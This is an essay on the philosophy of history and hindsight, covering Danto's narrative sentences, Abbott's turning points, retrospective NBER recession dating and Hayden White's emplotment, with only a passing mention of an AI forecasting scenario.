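# Narrative emplotment and the after-the-fact construction of turning points, from historical writing to AI scenarios

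## What is a turning point, and why can it be named only later?

A turning point is an event after which things run differently than before. Historians apply the term to battles and elections, sociologists to the marriage or job that redirects a life, and economists to the month in which growth gives way to decline. Identifying one requires comparing what came before the event with what came after, which nobody can do on the day it happens. The American philosopher Arthur Danto concluded in the 1960s that an event becomes a turning point only in light of what came afterwards. Louis Mink and Hayden White argued that the historian also supplies the plot that joins events into a story. White used the term "emplotment" for arranging events into a recognisable kind of story, such as a tragedy or a romance.

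A scenario describes a possible future for planning, warning or forecasting. Unlike historians, scenario writers often name the decisive month before anything has happened. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about advanced artificial intelligence, places its decisive choice in October 2027. Either scenario writers claim to know what Danto thought nobody could know, or they mean something different by "turning point" than historians do.

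The historian Nils Gilman writes in *Thinking Historically about the Future* that historians know how things turned out, and that this knowledge guides even their choice of what to study. Nobody writes about Paris in 1789 without knowing that the Terror is four years away. People in the present have no such guide, because the present could be the early part of several different histories. Gilman's example is influencer culture, which may dominate the next half-century, in which case historians will trace its origins, or may end up as a passing oddity.

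### Chronicle and story

A chronicle is a dated list of events, each described only by what people could know when it happened. Medieval annals come close to this. In *The New Annalistic*, the German historian Lucian Hölscher notes that their writers recorded each year's remarkable events in strict order, usually without explaining how they came about or what followed. Hölscher, drawing on Danto, White and others, says a story needs at least a starting situation, a different final situation, and a middle in which the first changes into the second. He calls that middle the turning-point. A turning point in this sense is a position in a plot, so a plot without an end has no turning point.

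An event also differs from a description of it. On 30 January 1933 Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany, and anyone could truthfully report that the same evening. The right-wing parties that had backed the appointment expected the responsibilities of office to tie Hitler down and calm the political situation. Later historians call the same event the first step towards dictatorship. Nothing that took place on 30 January changed in the meantime, but the years that followed made a new description of it true. (Danto's name for a sentence that describes an earlier event by referring to a later one is a narrative sentence.)

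Revision can also reduce an event's importance. Hölscher recalls that until the summer of 1989, observers thought the resignation of East German leader Erich Honecker might be the turning point in the country's development. When Honecker resigned in October, it was one more episode in the regime's collapse. Historians now give more weight to the Leipzig demonstrations earlier that month and to the opening of the Berlin Wall on 9 November.

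Hölscher thinks that historians rarely come across an important event that people at the time failed to notice, and that hindsight more often changes our view of what an event meant than of whether it mattered. For example, people saw at the time that Hitler's appointment as chancellor in 1933 was momentous, but many were wrong about where it would lead. Hölscher supports his claim with examples rather than a count, however, and events that nobody noticed leave fewer records for historians to find.

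### Abbott's definition

The sociologist Andrew Abbott made hindsight part of the definition of a turning point in *On the Concept of Turning Point* (1997), later reprinted in his book *Time Matters*. He starts from trajectories, which are stretches of a life or a process that keep their overall direction through many small variations. A turning point is the shorter stretch between two trajectories. Abbott writes that the turn "contrasts with a relative straightness outside (both before and after)" (quoted in Limited Inc's 2021 blog post *turning points*).

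Suppose a graph shows a quantity rising by two units a month up to some date and falling by one unit a month from then on. The turn is the change in slope. A measurement taken on that date, however exact, cannot show the turn, because a single point has no slope. Even the first few lower readings do not establish the turn, since a rising trajectory can include small falls.

Daniela Reimer's *Subjective and Objective Dimensions of Turning Points* quotes Abbott's condition for telling a true turning point from a random episode. The periods before and after it must differ in direction, or one must be orderly and the other random. *A Life History and Mixed Methods approach to examining Turning Points* (O'Carroll and Gray, 2010) lists the four kinds of turning point that Abbott derives from this condition. In the first three, a person moves from one stable trajectory to another, from disorder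 into stability, or from stability into disorder. In the fourth, the result depends on the order of events within the turning point itself.

Abbott illustrates disorder with research on young offenders. Some drifted through occasional crime, changing jobs and changing friends, while others settled into one job and one marriage. When a man marries after years of drifting, nobody can tell on the wedding day whether the marriage begins a settled period or is one more event in the unsettled one.

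Abbott also argues that if past prices and today's price were enough to recognise the top of a stock market curve, a program could beat the market by selling at every top and buying at every bottom. He holds that this is impossible because a top is defined partly by later prices, which nobody has seen yet. The argument is weaker than it looks because share prices are a special case. Traders who foresee a fall sell at once and so bring it forward. Other curves are much easier to foresee. In the northern hemisphere the length of the day peaks at the summer solstice, and almanacs print the date years ahead because astronomers know the later course as well as the earlier one. Abbott's definition therefore requires knowledge of the later part of the curve, from whatever source. People have to wait for that knowledge only where no theory can supply it, as in most of history and most of economics.

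Legewie and Tucci (2019), in *Conceptualizing Turning Points in Socio-economic Trajectories*, also object that a definition based on the high and low points of a curve fits income better than occupation, because a nurse who becomes a carpenter has changed course without passing a high or low point. They add that a high point may be part of a regular cycle and mark no lasting change. An observer would therefore have to wait longer to see whether the curve repeats. They still accept Abbott's point that researchers can identify a turning point only after enough time has passed to show whether a new trajectory has begun, and they report wide agreement on it.

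### How economists date a recession

The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation, keeps the standard chronology of expansions and recessions in the United States. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a peak as the month in which a range of economic indicators reach their highest level, followed by a significant decline. It defines a trough as the month in which activity reaches a low point and begins to rise again for a sustained period. Because both definitions refer to later months, the committee announces each date in retrospect.

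| Turning point | Month | Date of announcement | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 months |
| Trough | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 months |
| Peak | February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 months |
| Trough | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 months |

The committee has made twelve such announcements since 1980, each four to 21 months after the turning point. The lag averages a little over seven months for peaks and about fifteen for troughs. Waiting helps the committee set dates that last, and it has not changed one since its creation in 1978.

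A peak in output can be identified only later because it depends on later figures. Suppose an index of output is 100 in December, 99 in January and 98.5 in February. If it rises to 99.5 in March and 101 in April, the decline was temporary and December was an ordinary month in a long expansion. If it falls to 95 by autumn, December was the peak.

Something close to this happened in 2008. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) gives March 2001 as the latest peak, although the committee would later name December 2007, the month that had just ended, as a new one. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) describes mixed evidence from the following months. Payroll employment fell every month after December 2007, but gross domestic product rose slightly in each of the first two quarters of 2008, and sales in manufacturing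 and trade did not peak until June. Another measure of employment had peaked in November 2007 but rose temporarily in April. In the summer of 2008 an observer could have reasonably argued either that a recession had begun or that it had not. The committee first determined that the decline was large enough to count as a recession, and only then identified the month in which it had begun.

After the peak in February 2020, the economy departed from its earlier course almost at once. New claims for unemployment insurance reached unprecedented levels in the last two full weeks of March, and the committee named the peak in June. Fortune (2020) reported that day that the committee had made its decision because employment and production had fallen so far and the fall had reached the whole economy. The committee judged that so deep a fall would count as a recession even if it was brief. The recession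 lasted two months, but the committee took fifteen months to announce that it had ended.

Troughs take longer to name because a rise from a low point may be the start of an expansion or only a pause in the same recession, and the committee decides which it is by the length and strength of the upturn. In April 2010, ten months after the low point of June 2009, the committee issued an announcement that *Official BCDC Announcements*, by committee member Jeffrey Frankel, lists as "No Trough Announced". An earlier case justifies this caution. On 8 July 1981 the committee announced that a recession had ended in July 1980. Six months later it announced that the next recession had begun from a peak in July 1981, the same month in which it had declared the previous one over.

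The figures are also revised. In 2026 Econbrowser's *Peak in Personal Income ex-Transfers*, a post on an economics blog, showed that a revision had shifted the peak of one of the committee's main income series from January 2026 back to September 2025. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) reported that a further revision in September 2026 put income 1.6 percent above its January 2025 level, where the previous release had put it below that level. In November, Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reported that revised data had lowered industrial production and raised output growth. The Bureau's chronology still ended with the trough of April 2020. If the committee had named a peak in the spring, it would have relied on figures that had been revised by the autumn.

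Somebody who said in December 2007 "this is the peak" would have been right, but the remark would have been a forecast that only the events of 2008 could confirm. Even after waiting, the committee has to use judgement. It has no fixed rule for weighing its indicators, so the dates depend partly on which data its members think matter.

### Two questions to keep apart

The December 2007 peak marks when the economy changed direction. The causes of the recession may lie years earlier, and nothing in particular has to have happened that month to cause it. Whether an event changed what followed is therefore a separate question from whether it is the turning point in someone's story.

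Answering yes to the first question means claiming that what follows would be different, or differently probable, if the event went another way. García-Montoya and Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, describe critical events in this sense, as occurrences with large consequences for a case's later development. Evidence for such a claim comes from comparison. Reimer recounts how the sociologist Glen Elder followed Californians born in the 1920s and found that disadvantaged young men who entered military service early later did better than others, while service disrupted the lives of men who entered late. Elder's comparison is evidence about how service affected these men, whether or not any of them saw enlistment as the moment when his life turned.

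An event announced as a turning point may turn out not to be one. *Turning points* (2008), a post on the blog Understanding Society, asked on 28 September, nine months into a recession that the NBER had not yet declared, whether the financial crisis was a turning point. The post recalls Nguyen van Thieu's arrival in office in South Vietnam in 1967, which people hailed as a new era but which left the old policies in place.

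The second question depends on the story as well as on the event. Honecker's resignation is an episode in a history of the East German collapse, but in a biography of Honecker it would almost certainly be the turning point. The resignation had the same effects in both books, which differ in their subject and in where the author stops. An event's retrospective significance is the importance it has because of later events and the story told about them, and even an event that changed rather little can have it. Enz (2015), writing with Jennifer Talarico on how people remember their own lives, warns that the causal link between a remembered turning point and the change people credit to it may be weak or even illusory, however strongly they feel it. The label can still have effects, since people go on to set goals by it.

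A surgeon can say before an operation that the patient's survival depends on it. That is a difference-making claim, and the records of similar patients can support or refute it in advance. A biographer can judge later whether the operation was the turning point of the patient's life, because that depends on events the surgeon cannot foresee, such as whether the patient founds a company ten years later or dies in a road accident the following month.

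## Why could nobody in 1618 say that the Thirty Years War had begun?

On 23 May 1618 a group of Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of the emperor's governors and their secretary out of a castle window. Historians usually date the start of the Thirty Years War from this event. A bystander could have reported who fell, who pushed them and why, and might have added that a war was starting, but could not have reported the start of a thirty-year war, because nobody knew that the fighting would last until 1648. Danto built a theory of historical knowledge on observations like this, first in the article "Narrative Sentences" (1962) and then in the book *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965).

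Haddock, in *Danto's Dialectic*, explains Danto's argument that coming later makes historical knowledge possible, because much of what historians know about an event is how it connects with things that happened afterwards. Danto was answering an old worry that historians might know more if they had been there, since they cannot watch the events they study and have to work from documents and remains.

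### The perfect witness

Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down immediately. The Chronicler lacks only knowledge of the future. The Chronicler's entry for 23 May 1618 would describe the men being pushed from the window and the thoughts of those who pushed them, but it would not contain the sentence "The Thirty Years War began today." The entry for the day of Isaac Newton's birth would record a birth in a Lincolnshire village, but not that the child would become a great physicist.

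Another of Danto's examples is that Aristarchus anticipated in 270 BC the theory Copernicus published in 1543. The philosopher Paul Roth treats it as one of the standard cases in *The Pasts* (2012). A chronicler in 270 BC could have recorded what Aristarchus believed about the earth and the sun, but not that he was anticipating anybody.

Danto's narrative sentences refer to two events at different times but describe only the earlier one. A narrative sentence describes the earlier event, E1, by its relation R to the later event, E2, and is true only if both events happened and R holds between them. In the Prague case, E1 is the revolt of 1618, E2 is the peace of 1648, and R is "began the war that ended with". In Newton's case, E1 is a birth, E2 is the publication of the *Principia* in 1687, and R is "was the birth of the author of". Someone keeping a chronicle between the two events can record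 E1 but not E2, and so cannot write any sentence that needs both.

Certain words signal this structure. In *Knowledge and Narrative*, van den Akker lists "anticipates", "gave rise to" and "correctly predicted". Danto also put every statement of cause and effect in this class, which makes it far wider than the famous examples suggest. Haddock's illustrations include the claim that Margaret Thatcher brought on the Falklands War of 1982 by deciding to recall a British warship, and the claim that striking a match caused it to light. The Ideal Chronicler could record the striking and, a moment later, the flame, but could not write in the entry for the striking that it caused anything.

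Haddock questions how much the Chronicle really lacks. A copy that ran to 1700 would contain both the revolt of 1618 and the peace of 1648, and a reader could work out from the two entries that a thirty-year war had begun in Prague. Only the latest events in the record would have no recorded future. The doubt is fair, but nobody writing the entry for 1618 could have recorded that the Thirty Years War had begun, however much they knew about that year, because the information needed to add it was not available until 1648.

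So nobody can describe an event completely while there is still a future. Even if historians in 1700 had listed every relation between the revolt in Prague and everything since, the events of 1701 would have allowed new descriptions of the revolt. Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, quotes Danto: "Completely to describe an event is to locate it in all the right stories". Some of those stories have not happened yet. Van den Akker points out that it remains open which events will come and which of them future historians will care about. This dependence on historians' interests led Danto to concede "an element of sheer arbitrariness" in historical description.

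The two-event structure does not, by itself, put a sentence out of reach. An almanac can name the longest day in advance, so the argument also needs the later event to be unpredictable. Roth (2017), in *Essentially narrative explanations*, builds this in when he says that a narrative sentence expresses a truth that people could neither know nor predict at the time. For a war in 1618 the condition plainly holds, since no theory gave the length of wars. Danto's conclusion is therefore as strong as our inability to foresee the later event, which is considerable in politics and slight in astronomy. (Danto went on to use it against philosophers who claimed to know where history as a whole was heading.)

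### Unknowable, not yet true, or impossible to put into words

The claim that nobody in 1618 could say "The Thirty Years War has begun" can mean that the sentence was already true but nobody could know it, that it was not yet true, or that people had no words for what was happening.

If an astrologer in Prague had written "this war will last thirty years" on the evening of 23 May 1618, Danto would have said that the sentence was not yet true or false, rather than true but unknowable. He followed Aristotle in holding that statements about an open future are neither true nor false until events settle them. He noticed that the same problem affects narrative sentences, which describe past events in terms of later ones. His example relies on the story that the statesman Talleyrand was the father of the painter Delacroix. In 1800 Delacroix was a small child, and he did not paint *The Death of Sardanapalus*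 until 1827. If the sentence "Talleyrand fathered the man who painted *The Death of Sardanapalus*" was true in 1800, it was already settled then that the child would paint that picture. Danto preferred to say that a sentence about the past can be true at one time and not at another.

Van den Akker thinks Danto was misled by the grammar here. "The Thirty Years War begins" looks like a present-tense report, but its meaning requires both the beginning and the end of the war to be over. It is really a past-tense statement, so it is never a statement about the present that lacks a truth value. On this account, the astrologer could predict a thirty-year war in 1618, but nobody could say he had predicted it correctly until after 1648.

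Forecasters and historians also rely on different evidence. Van den Akker imagines a reader calling Danto's own book an instant classic in 1965, the year it came out. That reader would point to the book's reception. Somebody who called it a classic in 1985 could point to that year's new edition, a trace of what had happened since. Similarly, a forecaster in 1618 would have cited alliances and grievances, while a historian cites the treaties.

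In 1618, the sentence "The Thirty Years War has begun" was either true but unknown or not yet true. People at the time had good reason to believe the same things in either case, but the answer matters for whether the past changes.

The third possibility, that people lacked the words, comes from Louis Mink. In a 1968 essay he sorted descriptions of events into five types, the last three of which people living at the time could not have given. Type three refers to later events, as Danto's descriptions do. Type four depends on techniques developed later, as in "Richard II died of a coronary embolism". Type five depends on concepts that nobody yet had, as when a Marxist historian describes the Roman proletariat. Mink thought that missing concepts limit historical knowledge as much as missing events do, and that Danto had not made this clear enough.

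They limit it in a different way, however. A modern doctor with modern equipment at Richard II's deathbed in 1400 could have diagnosed an embolism, if there was one. No instrument in Prague in 1618 could have detected that the war would last until 1648. Roth uses the fourteenth-century plague to separate the two cases. Its victims did not know what disease they had, which was ordinary ignorance of a fact about their own bodies. They also could not know that the Black Death had begun, because the long epidemic that later generations call by that name had yet to unfold.

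Danto's Ideal Chronicler knows everything that happens, but Danto did not specify which concepts the Chronicler has, and whether it would miss the embolism depends on them. Northcott stipulates that a person can have full information about a photograph without having the concepts to recognise what it shows. If the same is true of the Chronicler, it would miss both the embolism and the war. If it had every concept that anyone will ever invent, it would record the embolism but still miss the war.

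### What people at the time can say

Many of the true things people say about their own actions refer to the future. After 1618 Frederick, the Elector Palatine, was trying to gain the crown of Bohemia and later to regain it. He negotiated with France and England and looked for money. The Ideal Chronicler could record all of this as it happened, even though the description mentions a crown Frederick did not yet have.

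Danto used gardening to explain the difference between a statement of intention and a narrative sentence. "Jones is planting a rose" remains true even if frost kills the rose before it comes up, because the sentence describes what Jones was doing and meant to do. "Jones is planting a prize-winning rose" is true only if a rose from that plant later wins a prize. Danto called verbs such as "planting" project verbs, and he let the Ideal Chronicler use them. A statement of intention needs only E1, including the state of mind that goes with it, while a narrative sentence also needs E2. The test is whether the sentence would still be true if the world ended that night. "The nobles are defying the emperor" would still be true, but "The nobles are starting the Thirty Years War" would not.

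Frederick's ambitions help us understand his actions, but, as Danto observed, his importance in the history of the war comes largely from consequences he never intended. Historians describe actions both by what the agent intended and by what followed. Ahlskog argues that any retrospective description of an action depends on the agent's own view of it. Van den Akker accepts this and sees no conflict with Danto, since nobody can have planted a prize-winning rose without planting a rose.

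Haddock doubts that the line between chronicle and narrative is so clean. "She rang the bell" covers both a pull on the rope and the later sound of the bell, which makes it a small narrative sentence. "She is ringing the bell" avoids that difficulty, but it describes an action that may never be completed, so it may not pick out a particular event for a chronicler to record. If both points are right, the Ideal Chronicle contains no actions at all, not even "threw the governors out of the window", which covers a push and a fall. Haddock does not think the argument conclusive, but it suggests that even the most ordinary reports describe events in light of what happened seconds later, and that Danto's historical examples are larger cases of something common.

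People at the time can also say that an event is important. After the allies against Napoleon met at Chaumont in 1814, the British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, wrote of "a great moral change coming in Europe". The historian Glenda Sluga, whose work van den Akker uses for his examples, describes the meeting as anticipating later international politics. Castlereagh could express a hope or make a forecast, perhaps with good reason, but he could not describe the meeting by its place in a development that had hardly started. Researchers have used diplomatic cables to test how often such contemporary judgements turn out right.

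### Does the past itself change?

If "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" became true only in 1648, then something about 1618 seems to have changed thirty years later. But Roth notes that Danto did not mean his argument to challenge realism about the past, the view that what happened does not depend on what anyone later thinks of it.

The philosopher David Weberman went further than Danto in a 1997 article arguing for "the nonfixity of the historical past". According to a post on the website of the magazine First Things (First Things' *Nonfixity of past*), Danto's claim is about knowledge, that later events alter our descriptions of events that stay the same, whereas Weberman claims that the events themselves acquire new properties as later ones occur. He separates a fixed "skeletal" past, roughly what physically happened, from a "thick" past that grows. The men's fall from the window did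 not change physically, but it later gained the property of having started a thirty-year war.

One objection is that a thing does not change merely because its relations do. When a boy outgrows his father, the father becomes the shorter of the two though his own height stays the same, which the philosopher Peter Geach called a "mere Cambridge change". Weberman, in *Cambridge changes revisited*, answers that some things are what they are because of properties that physics cannot capture. When a woman's husband dies in another town, nothing physical happens to her at that moment, but she becomes a widow and her legal and social position changes. According to First Things' *Cambridge Non-Events*, Weberman counts being the beginning of a new epoch as a property of this sort, and wars and revolutions as things that have such properties. He regards his view as compatible with realism.

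Roth is sympathetic but points to a weakness that Weberman admits. Nobody has a rule for how thin a description must be to belong to the skeletal past. For example, "threw the governors out" already involves offices and intentions.

The Finnish philosopher Veli Virmajoki argues in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler* (2025), and in more detail in a blog post, *Fixity of the Past*, that the thought experiment confuses the properties of events with the relations between them. The Ideal Chronicler may record only what is the case at each moment, so the Chronicle by definition leaves out relations between different times. The new truth in 1648 is about how 1618 and 1648 are related, not about 1618 alone. Virmajoki compares saying that the earlier event gains a property when the later one occurs to saying that the Earth gains the property of being 384,400 kilometres from the Moon at the place where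 the Moon is. The distance holds between the two bodies, so it makes no sense to look for it at either one.

This fits Danto's own analysis well, since R was a relation from the start, and it accounts for everything in the Prague example without supposing that the past changes. Weberman can still say that historians study the outbreak of the war, and that nothing counts as the outbreak of a thirty-year war apart from its relation to the end. The disagreement is then about whether "the outbreak of the Thirty Years War" names something in addition to the revolt or describes the revolt by its consequences, which no archival evidence could settle. Virmajoki's answer assumes less, and historians lose nothing by adopting it.

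Roth (2020) takes a more radical position than Weberman, arguing in *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation* that the idea of an Ideal Chronicle is incoherent because events exist only under descriptions that interested people give. A Chronicler told to write down everything would have to decide what counts as one entry, since a glance may be an event or a fragment of one. Roth also cites Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which a husband, his wife and a robber give incompatible accounts of what happened in a forest. He concludes that a chronicle containing every description would contradict itself, and that a consistent one would leave something out.

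This argument seems too quick. If witnesses contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, and a chronicler who knows other minds could record what each of the three believed or pretended without endorsing any of it. The problem of units is more serious, but van den Akker thinks Mink and Roth both overstate it, because Danto needs only an ideally good witness who produces ideally good reports.

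Roth also draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking to connect Mink's point about concepts that people in the past lacked with the claim that the past can change. During the nineteenth century, doctors and statisticians came to treat suicide as a sign of insanity. Roth holds that a new classification like this changes what people in earlier times did, because an action is intentional only under some description and the available descriptions have changed. A realist can accept this history and reject Roth's conclusion. The earlier deaths now fall under a category that the dead had never heard of, much as Richard II's death falls under "embolism" in Mink's example.

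### Does history need its own kind of explanation?

When Danto wrote, many philosophers accepted Carl Hempel's model, which explains an event by deriving it from general laws and the conditions at the time. Hempel's example was a car radiator that bursts on a freezing night. This can be told as a story about an owner who forgot the antifreeze, but in Hempel's model the explanation comes from the laws about water and pressure, and the story adds nothing essential. Danto held that explanations by story and by law are logically compatible, according to *Acts, Events, and Stories*, a study of how his view developed.

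Roth claims that some explanations cannot be recast in this way. In 1951 Ronald Reagan starred in the comedy *Bedtime for Bonzo*. Nobody then could have predicted that he would become president, and no law connects the two events. Until he won the 1980 election, there was nothing to explain. Roth concludes that only an account of the steps from the earlier event to the later one can explain how the film's star became president, which makes the explanation "essentially narrative". He adds that wars and revolutions, unlike chemical elements, have no standard definition, so historians decide what they are explaining as they explain it.

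Northcott accepts Danto's cases but denies that they make history special. When a population splits in two, biologists can't tell until many generations later whether the split was the origin of a new species or a temporary separation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote of speciation that "you can't tell that it is occurring at the time it occurs". The NBER likewise dates recessions only in retrospect.

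Northcott also describes cases in which the fact already existed but observers lacked the concept for it. In 1831 Charles Darwin searched the rocks of a Welsh valley for fossils with the geologist Adam Sedgwick. Neither noticed the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left around them, although Darwin wrote years later that the signs were as plain as those of a house fire. Old photographs of the sky include black holes, though the astronomers who took them had no such concept. Northcott uses the term "explanatory trickiness" for cases where somebody may have all the information available at the time and still not know what an event explains. This happens because the matter is not yet settled, as with the species, or because nobody has thought of the right concept, as with the black holes. He thinks both reasons apply to the Thirty Years War.

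So retrospective description is not unique to history. Roth could agree with much of this, because he also wants to bring history and science closer together. But he argues that science itself depends on narrative, whereas Northcott wants to show that ordinary theories of explanation already cover history.

Northcott has the better argument on that last point. We can state what needs explaining only in retrospect, but it does not follow that the explanation must be a story. Northcott uses the philosopher James Woodward's theory, on which one event causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. After 1648 a historian can apply this theory by asking whether a long war would have come without the revolt in Prague. The answer is available only in retrospect, but so is a narrative. Mink had argued that Danto's cases refute Hempel's model, since we may predict that famine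 will cause migration but not who will leave, when, or where they will go. Northcott replies that it was already clear without Danto that historians rarely have the kind of laws Hempel's model requires, and that nobody, on any theory, can explain an event under a description that does not exist yet.

A weaker form of Roth's view can still hold. Historians cannot observe a Europe in which the revolt never happened. To judge what would have happened without it, they trace how the revolt led to Frederick's bid for the crown and how others responded to that bid, and they ask at each step what else could have followed. They are then using narrative to gather support for a causal claim, and it need not be a separate kind of explanation.

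Northcott also argues that Danto's cases matter little in practice. Ordinarily, the more we learn about the present, the better we can explain what is going on. In a case like Prague, he says, further research at the time adds nothing to our knowledge of what the event explains, because that is not yet settled. But everyone already knows, he adds, that we can't confirm an explanation of something until it is settled. His point about research holds only because he sets prediction aside. A diplomat in 1618 who learned which princes were borrowing money and who had promised troops to whom could have better estimated the chance of a long war, though he still could not have known that he had seen the start of a thirty-year war. As for Northcott's second point, people regularly announce on the day of an event that a new era has begun, so either they have forgotten that confirmation has to wait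 or they mean their announcements as predictions.

The argument continues. Roth used the Ideal Chronicler again in a 2025 special issue of the *Journal of the Philosophy of History*, and Virmajoki (2025) complained in *Practice as Smokescreen* that nobody in the issue had answered his objection. But neither Virmajoki nor Northcott disputes what Danto said about the entry for 1618. Northcott agrees that an Ideal Chronicle would be inadequate as history. Virmajoki agrees that historians describe relations across time that the Chronicler cannot record, and adds that every explanation is retrospective in this sense, since one event cannot explain another that has not occurred. He thinks this is trivial, while Roth thinks it should change our idea of what the past is.

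Even if the point is trivial, it also applies to the phrase "turning point", which relates an event to what followed, just as "began the Thirty Years War" does. A witness who called the revolt of 23 May 1618 a turning point that evening would have been making a forecast, which we would have to judge by the grounds the witness had at the time.

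## Do historians find plots in events or put them there?

Danto's argument about 1618 concerns single sentences, but a history book also has a shape that no single sentence states. The historian opens with one event, closes with another, and treats some event in between as the turning point. In the 1970s the American historian Hayden White and the philosopher Louis Mink argued that historians make this shape, although most readers assume they discover it.

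### From chronicle to plot

In *Metahistory*, a study of nineteenth-century European historical thought, White (1973) divided the making of a history into steps. The first step produces a chronicle, which has no real beginning or end because it starts when the chronicler starts writing and can go on indefinitely. The historian then makes a story by including some events, leaving out others, and giving each one a role, such as opening or closing the story. White's example is the death of a king, which is just another entry in the chronicle but may begin one story, end another and be a passing episode in a third. Sentences that assign these roles are often narrative sentences in Danto's sense. White made one up about a king who goes to Westminster in June 1321 and meets the man who will eventually challenge him for his throne.

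Emplotment comes last and gives the story a plot, so that readers learn what kind of story it is as well as what happened next. White took four kinds of plot from the literary critic Northrop Frye and allowed that there may be others.

In a romance the hero, who may be a whole people, triumphs over the world that held him captive. In a comedy opposing forces reconcile for a while, and society is healthier for the conflict. In a tragedy the protagonist falls, and the onlookers learn the limits within which people must live. In a satire people remain captives of their world, and the resolution that the other modes lead readers to hope for never comes. White found romance in the French historian Jules Michelet, comedy in Leopold von Ranke, tragedy in Alexis de Tocqueville and satire in Jacob Burckhardt.

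Each of White's modes calls for its own kind of turning point, though he did not list them himself. A romance needs a breakthrough, when the hero first proves stronger than what opposes him. A comedy turns when enemies find that they can live together. In a tragedy, the turn is often an act that looks sensible or even admirable at the time, and the characters see its significance only after the fall. A satire may contain a moment that everybody takes for a turning point but that changes nothing.

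In "The Historical Text as Literary Artifact" (1974), White illustrated the same idea with letters of the alphabet. If five events in order of date are a, b, c, d and e, a historian who writes A, b, c, d, e makes the first event explain the rest, as Rousseau did when he traced society's troubles to the origin of inequality. A historian who writes a, b, c, d, E explains everything by its end, as Augustine did in *The City of God*. White noted that this last event may be one that the writer only projects. Capitalising a letter in the middle produces a turning point, again without changing the events or their order.

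### One republic, three turning points

The French Second Republic lasted less than five years, and historians agree on its main dates. In February 1848 crowds in Paris brought down King Louis-Philippe. In March a provisional government gave the vote to all adult men, which raised the electorate from about a quarter of a million to more than nine million. In April these voters elected an assembly with few radicals. In June the government moved to close the National Workshops, which paid the unemployed of Paris, and the workers revolted. The army crushed them in four days. In December Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon I, won the presidency with about three-quarters of the vote.

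The assembly took the vote away from some three million men in May 1850. In July 1851 it fell short of the majority needed to let Bonaparte stand for a second term. On 2 December 1851 he dissolved the assembly with the army's help and announced that all men could vote again. Exactly a year later he became the Emperor Napoleon III.

| Subject of the history | Begins | Ends | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
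| How the Paris workers lost their revolution | February 1848 | December 1848 | The June uprising |
| How a president became an emperor | December 1848 | December 1852 | The coup of December 1851 |
| How French men won the vote | 1830 | 1875 | The decree of March 1848 |

The coup falls outside the first history and is the turning point of the second. In the third it is an odd episode, because the man who destroyed the republic also restored voting rights that its assembly had cut back, though he left voters little to decide.

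Moving the end of a story can also change its mode. A supporter of Bonaparte who ended his book in 1852 could write a comedy about quarrelling classes that made peace under a strong ruler. He would have struggled to keep that plot in a new edition after September 1870, when Bonaparte, by then emperor, surrendered to the Prussians at Sedan. A republican could write a tragedy in which the republic generously gave all men the vote in March 1848 and they elected the man who destroyed it. Karl Marx's *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) opens with the remark that great events happen twice, first as tragedy and then as farce, which puts the book close to satire.

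White later argued that Marx's book has the same plot as Gustave Flaubert's novel *Sentimental Education*. Carrard (2019) explains in *Hayden White, Postmodern Anxieties, and the Linguistic Turn* that in both books the hero moves towards an ironic view of the world. Marx's hero is the French bourgeoisie, and Flaubert's is a young man named Frédéric. White thought the two books make different claims to truth. Historians can check Marx's people and situations in the archives, but they cannot check Frédéric there.

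Once a historian has chosen a subject and two dates, they have much less freedom in choosing the turning point. A rival historian might dispute the first history, arguing that the real turn came in April 1848, because the new assembly would have closed the Workshops sooner or later whatever the workers did. The two would be disagreeing about causes, over whether the workers would have kept much of what they had won without the June uprising. Letters, votes and budgets can help settle that question, but no document can help in the same way to decide whether the history should stop in December 1848 or December 1852.

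### Are stories lived, or only told?

Mink gave a reason to think that the dates have to come from the historian. "Stories are not lived but told", he wrote in "History and Fiction as Modes of Comprehension" (1970), because life has no beginnings, middles or ends. When two people meet, the meeting becomes the start of a love affair only in the story they tell afterwards. Van den Akker quotes Mink as saying that only in retrospect are "battles decisive, and ideas seminal". Mink compared understanding a sequence of events to seeing a river from the air, upstream and downstream at once, which the people living through the events cannot do.

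White made a similar case about endings by comparing medieval records. Tezcan (2018) goes through his examples in *Hayden White ve Tarih Anlatısı Sorunu*, a survey of White's work. The annals of the monastery of St Gall leave many years blank, and they start and stop abruptly. Dino Compagni's early fourteenth-century chronicle of Florence, by contrast, tells a full story. Compagni was on the losing side of a fight between two factions, and he ends by predicting that Henry VII will come and punish the winners. White took this to show that an ending requires a moral judgement, since only someone who thinks an injustice has occurred will see its punishment as the end. Although White's argument doesn't depend on it, the punishment that closes Compagni's story never happened, because Henry died in 1313 without taking Florence.

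The American philosopher David Carr replied to Mink and White in *Time, Narrative, and History* (1986). He started from Edmund Husserl's account of melody, in which a listener hears a tune only by hearing each note as following earlier notes and leading to others. Carr held that action works the same way. Somebody who lays the foundations of a house experiences the work as the beginning of something, because she already has the finished house in mind. People also step back from what they are doing, explain it to themselves and others, and change course when the explanation stops making sense. They are "constantly striving, with more or less success, to occupy the story-teller's position", Carr wrote. He said the same of communities, which act on stories about where they have come from and where they are going. If he is right, historians continue a job that the participants began. The philosopher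 Alasdair MacIntyre also thought that people live stories before anyone tells them, and he held that they anticipate looking back on their actions even as they act.

Van den Akker uses Danto's point about later events against both. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus leaves the armoury door open, which lets his enemies arm themselves. He learns of the mistake later, but the narrator knows about it from the start. A narrator therefore does more than extend the agent's view.

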